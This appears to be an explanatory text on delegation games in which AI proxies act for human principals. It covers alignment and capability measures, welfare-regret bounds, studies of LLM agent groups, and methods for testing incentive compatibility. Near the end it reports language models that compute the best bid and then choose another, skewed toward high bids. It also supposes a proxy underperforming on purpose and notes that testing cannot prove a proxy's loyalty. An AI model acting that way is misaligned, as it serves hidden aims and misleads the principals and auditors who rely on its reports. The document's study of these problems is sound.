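Individual capability is the share of the available payoff that a proxy secures for its own goals, given what the others do:

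individual capability = (score obtained − worst available score)/(best available score − worst available score).

If the second car is on the autobahn, the first can score 3 by taking the autobahn too or 2 by taking the beachfront. A first car that chooses the autobahn nine times out of ten in this situation has a capability of 0.9.

Collective alignment measures how close the proxies' goals are to one another. It compares each proxy with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's total score:

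group scale = Σ(uᵢ − cᵢ)/Σmᵢ

collective alignment = 1 − Σ(mᵢ/Σmⱼ) × (distance between proxy i's normalized scores and the group scale),

where uᵢ is proxy i's score. For the two cars this comes to 1/3. Low collective alignment limits what any amount of cooperation can achieve. If each car could have its favourite outcome at the same time, they would average 6, but the best average they can actually reach is 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on this gap that shrinks to zero as collective alignment approaches 1, and for the cars the limit is exactly 2.

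Collective capability measures how far the proxies rise above what they would get by each acting alone. Let w* be their best possible average score, w₀ the average in their worst Nash equilibrium, and w_ε the lowest average they could fall to if each also made errors as large as its individual capability allows. Their collective capability is δ if they always achieve an average of at least

w_ε + δ × (w* − w₀).

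For cars that make no errors large enough to matter, w_ε and w₀ are both 3 and w* is 4. Cars with a collective capability of 0.5 average at least 3.5.

No measure can replace another, because each can take any value while the others stay the same. Even near-perfect collective alignment does not guarantee a good outcome. Suppose an airline has lost two travellers' identical suitcases, and each traveller claims a value between $2 and $100. The airline pays each of them the lower claim, adding $2 for whoever made it and deducting $2 from the other. Both travellers want high claims, and their payments never differ by more than $4. Yet each gains by undercutting the other by a dollar, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2.

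### The bound on the group's loss

The principals' welfare regret is the best average payoff they could get from any outcome minus the average they do get. Unlike the regret in earlier sections, it lets every proxy's action change, not just one. When both cars take the autobahn, it is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, for n principals,

welfare regret ≤ (4K/n) × ΣMᵢ(1 − individual alignment of proxy i)

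+ r* × (w₀ − w_ε)

+ r* × (1 − collective capability) × (w* − w₀)

+ R.

The top line is the allowance for misalignment. Mᵢ is the size of principal i's payoff scale, so a proxy's misalignment counts for more when its principal has more at stake. K is a constant that depends on the distance measure and equals 1 here. The factor of 4 appears because the bound compares the best outcome with the actual one and allows for the largest possible disagreement at each.

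The term with w₀ − w_ε covers individual error, and it can be far larger than the errors themselves. Suppose two proxies each earn 1 if both choose option A. If one chooses B, the other can earn at most 0.010, by choosing A, and earns 0.009 by choosing B. If both choose B, each gets 90% of what it could get given the other's choice, but together they get less than 1% of what was possible.

The next term measures the proxies' failure to cooperate, which is the part of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best average that they don't close.

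Both of these terms are in the proxies' points, and r* is an exchange rate that converts them into principals' payoffs. Each pair has its own rate, Mᵢ/mᵢ, which is 1/3 for the first passenger and car and 1 for the second. The bound uses a single r* somewhere between the lowest and highest rates, and R corrects for the difference:

R = (1/n) × Σ(Mᵢ − r*mᵢ) × (proxy i's normalized score at the principals' best outcome − its normalized score at the actual outcome).

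If every pair has the same rate, R is zero. It can also be made zero when the proxies all have the same preferences.

For two cars on the autobahn, the bound adds up as follows.

| Term | r* = 1/3 | r* = 2/3 | r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment of first car | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Misalignment of second car | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Individual error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure to cooperate | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
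| Unequal weighting (R) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Upper bound | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Actual welfare regret | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

(The paper's own worked example uses totals instead of averages and swaps the two passengers' rates. The table follows the definitions.)

The terms add up to 1.17 more than the passengers lose, whereas the out-of-reach loss and W add up exactly to a single principal's shortfall. Most of the excess comes from the second car, which disagrees with its passenger mainly about the outcome where it takes the beachfront alone. That outcome is neither the one that happened nor the best one, so the disagreement causes no loss, but the bound still includes 1.00 for it. The division between cooperation and weighting also depends on r*, which the analyst chooses.

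The terms also don't show which fix would help. If the first car adopted its passenger's preferences, it would take the beachfront, the second car would keep to the autobahn, and the passengers would get their best outcome without any cooperation. Fixing one car's goal would therefore recover the whole 2.5, although the bound's term for that car's misalignment is only 1.33.

### What perfect proxies can't guarantee

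Sourbut and colleagues show that even perfectly aligned, skilled and cooperative proxies guarantee only a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that no principal could do better without another doing worse. This outcome may not be the best one for the group.

Suppose only one of two cars can use a fast lane, which is worth $10 to the first passenger and $30 to the second. Each car ranks outcomes as its passenger does, but the first car's software counts a dollar as 4 points and the second's counts it as 1. Cars that cooperate perfectly maximize their total points, so they give the lane to the first passenger, for 40 points instead of 30. The passengers then average $5 when they could have averaged $15. The outcome is Pareto-optimal, because giving the lane to the second passenger would make the first one worse off.

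Individual alignment doesn't reveal this problem, because normalizing removes the units. It measures whether a car has the same preferences as its passenger over outcomes and gambles on those outcomes, but not how much weight the passenger gets when interests conflict. If both cars counted a dollar as the same number of points, the second passenger would get the lane. If the cars could also arrange payments, the second passenger could pay the first $20 for the lane and both would gain, so the original outcome would no longer be Pareto-optimal.

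Sourbut and colleagues can speak of the "welfare" of software because they use the proxies' average score only to describe how the proxies settle conflicts. Nearly any Pareto-optimal outcome maximizes some weighted total of scores, so proxies that cooperate act as if they had weights. The weights might come from the principals' instructions or from the rate at which the proxies can trade one good for another, and neither source has to be fair.

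How to measure the principals' own welfare is also a choice. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on six kinds of game, compares three measures: the players' total payoff, the payoff of the worse-off player, and the product of the players' gains over their lowest payoffs. The measures agree on the best outcomes in 90% of its scenarios, and every disagreement comes from Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. In the fast lane example, the total favours the second passenger, but the other two measures score both outcomes equally because one passenger gets nothing either way.

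### Simulations and estimates from data

Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each and averaged the principals' welfare over all the outcomes that fitted the measures. Welfare rose with each of the four measures. In further runs they used games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and held the other measures at values from 0 to 1. Welfare still rose with each measure, but the bound was looser in larger games and when the other measures were low.

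They conclude that alignment mattered more than capability in the small games, where coordinating is easy. Their finding that low collective alignment capped what the principals could get supports this. They also cite a gentler slope in welfare as individual alignment rises, but that would normally mean alignment mattered less. As with Dube's random games, the size of each effect depends on how the researchers drew the payoffs.

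In practice, analysts don't have the full table of payoffs, so Sourbut and colleagues used 100 random games of various sizes to test how well the measures can be estimated from a sample of outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. It can be estimated by comparing the principals' payoffs with the proxies' scores at the sampled outcomes, whereas estimating capability requires knowing what else the proxies could have achieved, and proxies may never produce those outcomes, whether they are skilled or not.

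A car that gives way on purpose also looks incompetent, because it scores 2 when it could have scored 3. The method therefore needs observations of the proxies acting both alone and together, and it gives only upper limits. For collective capability, the limit is the cooperating proxies' lowest average score divided by their highest. Cars whose average scores range from 3.5 to 4 would get an estimate of 0.875, although their collective capability is 0.5.

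The finding about alignment also rests on the generous assumption that the sample includes the proxies' own scores. A bidding program may have a written objective that an auditor can read, but a language model doesn't come with a list of scores for outcomes. Someone would have to infer those scores from its choices, and a poor choice could reflect either a wrong goal or a lack of skill.

### Groups of language models

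The closest test of the two-car example is *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), in which 50 copies of a GPT model repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of cars on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When the agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When one added sentence warned that many drivers would see the tip and might crowd that road, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

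In terms of the four measures, this is almost entirely individual error rather than a failure of cooperation, assuming the agents wanted short trips. With 47 cars on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road could have cut the trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Purely selfish drivers who chose well would have split almost evenly and come within a minute of the best average. Copies of one model made the same mistake together, so each agent's error made the others' worse. It helped to warn only some of the agents. In groups of 20 where the rest received yesterday's travel times, warning 5 agents reduced the average trip from 71 minutes to 65. Two other model families also became less willing to follow the tip after the warning, but they did not keep crowding onto one road.

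All-human groups stayed near an even split. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. The overall average was 71 minutes, well below the 95 in all-agent groups. Welfare regret, which is based on averages, would reflect this improvement but not the gap between the people who chose for themselves and those the agents represented.

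Shared goals can also fail to produce good results. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* instructed some strategies to favour the group and others to be selfish.

This 2026 paper includes a game in which the group does best when exactly half the players cooperate. Welfare was high once 40% to 50% of the strategies had group-minded instructions, depending on the model. When the share was much higher, too many players cooperated, because they shared a goal but had no way to settle who would cooperate and who wouldn't.

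Language models often fail to reach even Pareto-optimal outcomes. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models acting as buyers and sellers reached agreements easily, but only 21.2% of Claude's agreements and 14.5% of GPT-5.4's were close to Pareto-optimal. For both models, about 8% of agreements were also fair to both sides.

### One proxy each and no choice of report

Delegation games give each principal exactly one proxy, but many people now rely on the same few models. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that each advise many clients and want those clients to do well on average. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clients get −2 each if both cooperate and −4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5.

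Suppose one provider advises 90% of the clients and another advises the rest. The large provider tells all its clients to cooperate because they mostly meet one another, while the small provider tells all its clients to defect because they mostly meet cooperators. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small one's −0.4, both better than the −4 they would get if everyone defected. Shaki and colleagues prove that sharing a provider changes the one-round equilibria only if some provider advises clients on more than one side of the same interaction. A model used only by buyers, for example, would not change these equilibria.

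One principal can also have several proxies. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a user served by several imperfectly aligned AI systems. In its experiments, the user did better when there were more systems and when their misalignment score was lower. As in delegation games, the theory gives a worst-case guarantee, and most results were better than the guarantee.

The other restriction is that principals in a delegation game do nothing. The proxies' goals are fixed, so the model has no reports and no W, and it leaves out the strategic misreporting that Kolumbus and Nisan study. This omission matters most for how principals are weighted against each other. Suppose the designers of the two cars fix the fast-lane problem by counting every passenger's stated dollars equally. The first passenger values the lane at $10, but she can get it by claiming it is worth $40. Equal weights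 serve the group best when everyone is honest, but they also give her a reason to lie to a loyal proxy. She would no longer have that reason if whoever got the lane had to pay the other passenger's stated value, as in a second-price auction.

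## Measuring the loss in a working proxy

The losses in the earlier examples were easy to calculate because each example specified the rival's bids and the proxy's rule. An advertiser with real bidding software rarely knows either, so it has to estimate the parts of its loss by experiment.

### Four tests

The autobidder from the earlier example bids a quarter of the reported value, for reports up to 320, under a hard cap of 60. An advertiser with value 200 can measure the three parts of its loss without knowing this rule.

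The advertiser first reports many different values while its rival carries on as before, and compares the average profits. An honest report earns 25 per auction and the best report, 240 or more, earns 28, so the within-range regret W is 3.

Next, the advertiser bids without the software to look for actions the software never takes. A bid of 100 earns 33.33, which is 5.33 more than the best report earns. This gap combines the out-of-reach loss with the constraint loss. To separate them, the advertiser removes the cap and repeats the sweep. The best report now earns 32, so the cap accounts for 4.00 of the gap and the software's narrow range for the other 1.33.

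Finally, the advertiser measures the reaction effect by keeping one false report in place until its rivals' software has had time to adjust, then comparing its profits before and after the adjustment.

| Loss | Test | What the test requires | Can the principal run it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-range regret (W) | Compare reports while others behave as before | Control of the report and a record of results | Yes |
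| Out-of-reach loss | Act without the proxy and compare with the best report | Direct access to the auction | Yes, if the platform allows manual bids |
| Constraint loss | Repeat the sweep without the constraint | Control of the constraint | Only if it set the constraint itself |
| Reaction effect | Keep one report until others have adjusted | Time, and a similar market where nothing changed | Only roughly |

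The last test is the least reliable because demand may change while the rivals adjust. Stopping it early can also give the wrong result. In the Cournot example, the false report raises profit only after the rival has cut its output, so a short trial would have led the firm to abandon it by mistake.

### Noise in a sweep

In *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019) design an experiment for an advertiser that can see only whether it won and what it paid. In each period, the advertiser splits its auctions at random into equal blocks. It bids its true value in one block and tries a different bid in each of the others. To choose these bids, it adds an allowance for uncertainty to each bid's average profit so far and picks the bids with the highest totals. A bid's allowance shrinks as the advertiser tries it more often, so the method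 soon stops spending money on clearly bad bids.

With |B| candidate bids, T periods and n auctions per period, the error shrinks in proportion to

(|B|/T) × (ln T/n + √(ln T/n)).

The same design measures W if the advertiser varies its reports instead of its bids. The design assumes that the competition follows the same pattern throughout, so it excludes competitors' reactions.

Measuring the loss can take many auctions. In the example, the advertiser earns nothing in most auctions and about 150 from a win, so earnings vary between auctions by far more than 3, the difference in average earnings between the honest report and the best one. The advertiser needs about 6,300 auctions with each report to make that difference three times its standard error.

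Noise also makes W look too large, because the report with the best results owes them partly to luck. An autobidder that bids 50 whatever the advertiser reports has a W of zero. But if an advertiser tested 25 reports on it in 6,300 auctions each, the best report would appear to beat the honest one by about 1.4 on average. Choosing the best report from one half of the data and measuring its gain in the other half corrects this bias.

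Some platforms publish a bid landscape, which gives the estimated chance of winning at each bid. An advertiser can then calculate the expected profit from any bid, and has to use the software only to find out which bid it places for each report. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) built such landscapes from eBay closing prices. A simple calculator that chose the best bid from each landscape earned 98% of the highest possible profit on auctions it had not seen, so errors in the landscape cost only about 2%.

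Khaleti and colleagues gave the same landscapes to six small language models and found that the test itself can create a loss. When they cut the models off after 768 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, wrong answers cost 7% to 17% of the profit that the calculator's bids earned. They also allowed five of the models up to 4,096 tokens, and these recovered 91% to 100% of the calculator's lead over the same model without reasoning. The results also depended on when the researchers asked for the answer. Phi-4-mini-reasoning recovered 42% of that lead when they asked before marking its reasoning as finished, and 84% when they asked afterward.

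### Why exact computation is out of reach

Dube proves that no efficient method can calculate the gain from misreporting for every proxy by analyzing the code for the auction and all the proxies. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists do, that certain counting problems have no fast solution.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a delegation problem. In the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", for example, each letter belongs to a principal whose type is equally likely to be true or false, and whose proxy passes on her report unchanged. Another principal earns 0 if she tells the truth. If she lies, she earns 1 when the others' types make the formula true and 0 otherwise.

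Her average gain from lying is the share of combinations that make the formula true, here 4 out of 8, or 1/2. A program that could calculate this gain for any formula could therefore count the combinations that make it true. This counting problem is called #SAT, and every known method can take exponentially longer as the number of letters grows. With 60 letters, there are more than a billion billion combinations. Even deciding whether she could ever gain from lying is hard, because it means finding out whether any combination makes the formula true.

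The problem is hard because its description is short. A formula with 60 letters fits on a few lines. If the input were instead a table of the principal's payoff for every combination, a computer could add up the entries in time proportional to the table's length. That counts as efficient because the table is already enormous. A language model is closer to the formula, since the number of possible prompts multiplies with every added word.

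An approximate answer is much easier to get. A random sample of 10,000 combinations will usually estimate the share to within one percentage point, however many letters there are. The sample would almost certainly miss a single satisfying combination among a billion billion, but in that case the average gain from lying would be negligible.

*On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) finds a similar contrast for testers who can submit bids and see the results but can't read the code. If each of n participants submits one of two bids, finding a single violation of incentive compatibility can take about 2ⁿ queries. Detecting that a mechanism is far from incentive compatible, meaning that at least a share ε of its results would have to change, takes only about n/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 30 participants and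 ε = 1%, that is roughly 3,000 queries instead of a billion. However, this measure ignores how profitable each violation is, so a mechanism with a few very profitable lies could pass.

### How many samples a guarantee needs

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, work out how far an estimate from samples can fall short. The tester draws N samples of the other principals' types, averages the gain from each possible lie over the samples, and takes the largest average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true gain exceeds this estimate by at most

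2H√[(2d/N) × ln(eN/d)] + 2H√[ln(2n/δ)/(2N)].

Payoffs lie between −H and H, n is the number of principals, and e is about 2.718. The pseudo-dimension d measures how flexibly payoffs can vary with types and reports. It is 2 for a first-price auction of a single item. A proxy with a fixed rule can't raise it, because the proxy turns every report into a bid.

For two bidders with values and bids up to 300, and 95% confidence, the formula gives these allowances:

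| Samples (N) | Allowance for error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45.9 |
| 100,000 | 15.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.8 |

An advertiser with value 200 can earn at most 33.33 in the example, so the guarantee from 10,000 samples is useless to it. The allowance is large because it covers every type and every lie at once. If an advertiser knows its value, tests only 25 reports, and none of its bids exceeds 200, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives an allowance of only 7.4 for 10,000 samples.

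The guarantee assumes that the principals' types are independent and that the others report honestly. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, extend the method to rivals who bid strategically and to related types, such as those of two umbrella sellers who both value customers more when it rains. Their guarantee for related types is weaker because it covers the average gain over a principal's possible types instead of the gain at each one. They also report that they pointed out an error in an earlier result for related types by Balcan and colleagues, who then retracted it.

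### Searches that miss the best lie

Taking more samples doesn't help if the tester never tries the most profitable lie. Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with a first-price bidder who values an item at 1. Suppose the rival's four sampled bids all fall between 0.775 and 0.85. A tester who tries only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 finds no profitable bid, although a bid just above 0.85 would beat all four and earn almost 0.15.

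*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this error can become. It re-examines neural networks trained to run auctions, which take everyone's bids and decide who gets each item and what they pay. Developers look for profitable lies by starting from random false bids and repeatedly adjusting each one in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff. The search stops when small changes no longer help, which can happen far from the best lie.

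The developers of the network RegretFormer searched for gains from lying from a single starting point. With three bidders and ten items, each worth up to 1, they put the average gain at 0.005. You et al. found a gain of 0.366, about 70 times as much. For ALGnet, another network, the original search found a gain of 0.0016, but misreporting the value of just one item gained 0.0022. RegretNet's developers used 1,000 starting points, and their figure for auctions of this size held up.

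Searching for the best lie by trying every combination of 1,000 values for each of ten items would take 10³⁰ trials. You et al. instead find the best lie for each item separately, which takes only 10,000 trials, and use the results as starting points for a joint search. For ALGnet with five bidders, this took 1.2 hours and found the same gain as a search from 1,000 random starting points, which took 217 hours.

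Dube's sweep of language models avoided most of this problem because each report was a single number and the payoff was nearly flat around its peak. For a client with value 200, the best report under the soft cap is 380. The closest report in the sweep, 375, lowers the payoff by less than 0.01. A user who instructs a model in ordinary language can't search a grid of numbers this way.

### Upper bounds

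Searching for profitable lies gives only a lower bound on the gain from lying. An upper bound requires a proof that no better lie exists. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, build auction networks from linear pieces so that a standard solver can rule out whole regions of lies without trying them one by one. The usual search found only about 60% to 80% of the true gain on average.

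Each of these proofs covers one bidder at one combination of values. With two bidders and three items, a proof took 161 seconds on average, even though the networks were tiny by current standards. The method is far too slow for a large language model.

Dube recommends scoring every sample with a method that doesn't understate the gain, and then adding a statistical allowance. The result is safe but can be far too high, because the principal can choose a different lie for each sample. For example, W is zero for the autobidder that bids half the stated value. If an advertiser with value 200 knew each rival bid in advance, it could win at just above that bid whenever profitable, and would average 66.67 instead of 33.33. Dube's method would therefore put the gain from lying at 33.33 or more, even though the proxy is perfectly loyal. Balcan and colleagues avoid this by requiring the same lie for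 all the samples.

A designer can also prove a bound on how much a user could gain by misreporting to the software. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) presents a bidding algorithm for which this gain over T auctions is at most proportional to √T. The bound on the average gain per auction therefore halves whenever the number of auctions quadruples. It holds even if rivals adapt their bids to what has happened so far. But the gain is measured "in hindsight", which seems to mean that the calculation takes rivals' actual bids as given and ignores how they would have responded to a different report.

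### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Dube bounds how quickly it can go out of date. Suppose updates move the actions of n proxies by at most D each, and moving one action by a small amount changes a principal's payoff by at most L times that amount. Together, the moves then change any payoff by at most LnD. The gain from misreporting is the best payoff minus the honest one, and each can change by up to LnD, so the gain changes by at most 2LnD.

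The bound requires payoffs to change smoothly, but they jump when one bid overtakes another. Suppose a rival always bids 90 and an advertiser's software bids 91. The advertiser can gain at most 1 by misreporting. If an update lowers the software's bid to 89, the advertiser loses every auction and the gain from misreporting rises to about 110, a larger change than any reasonable value of L allows.

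Averaging over a rival's possible bids can smooth out the jump. If the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300, and an advertiser with value 200 never bids more than 200, the advertiser's expected payoff satisfies the condition with L = 2/3. With two proxies, the gain then changes by at most 8/3 × D.

Suppose a test puts the gain at no more than 3, and the platform wants to promise that it will stay below 5. The gain can rise by 2 before the promise fails, so the platform must test again before the bids have moved by more than 0.75 in total. If weekly updates move each bid by up to 0.1, the platform must run a new test at every eighth update, or seven tests a year, counting the first. If each test has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 35%. To keep that chance below 5% for the year, each test's chance of error must be about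 0.7%.

The rule can be very conservative. If the autobidder that bids half the stated value drifts by 0.75 and the rival's bids stay the same, an advertiser with value 200 loses about 0.002, while the rule allows for an increase of 2.

Knowing D is harder. An advertiser can record its own software's bids for a fixed set of reports and repeat the test each week, but it can't do the same for its rivals' software. A provider may also update a language model without changing its name, so a user may not know that the test result no longer applies.

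### What a certificate leaves out

Even an accurate certificate that W is small doesn't show whose goal a proxy pursues. The second-price test described earlier can rule out a particular bias but can't prove that the proxy is loyal to the principal.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only partly. Khaleti and colleagues' models often calculated the best option and then chose another, and their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. The same pattern would benefit a platform that wanted more revenue, although nobody had told these models to favour high bids. When a program flagged bids that conflicted with the model's own figures and replaced them with the calculator's choice, the models recovered 84–100% of the calculator's lead, up from 42–85%. The program did this without establishing why the models had chosen those bids.

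A certificate can also miss reactions by the platform. Balcan and colleagues point out that organizations that run repeated auctions may use past bids to set the terms of later auctions. Suppose a platform runs second-price auctions and sets an advertiser's minimum price each month at half its bid from the previous month. An advertiser with value 200 and a value-faithful autobidder reports honestly, faces a minimum price of 100 and earns 50 per auction against the usual rival. A sweep within any one month gives W = 0, because the minimum price is already fixed. But if the advertiser reports 160 every month, it earns 47.33 per auction in the first month and 53.33 in every later month, because its minimum price falls to 80.
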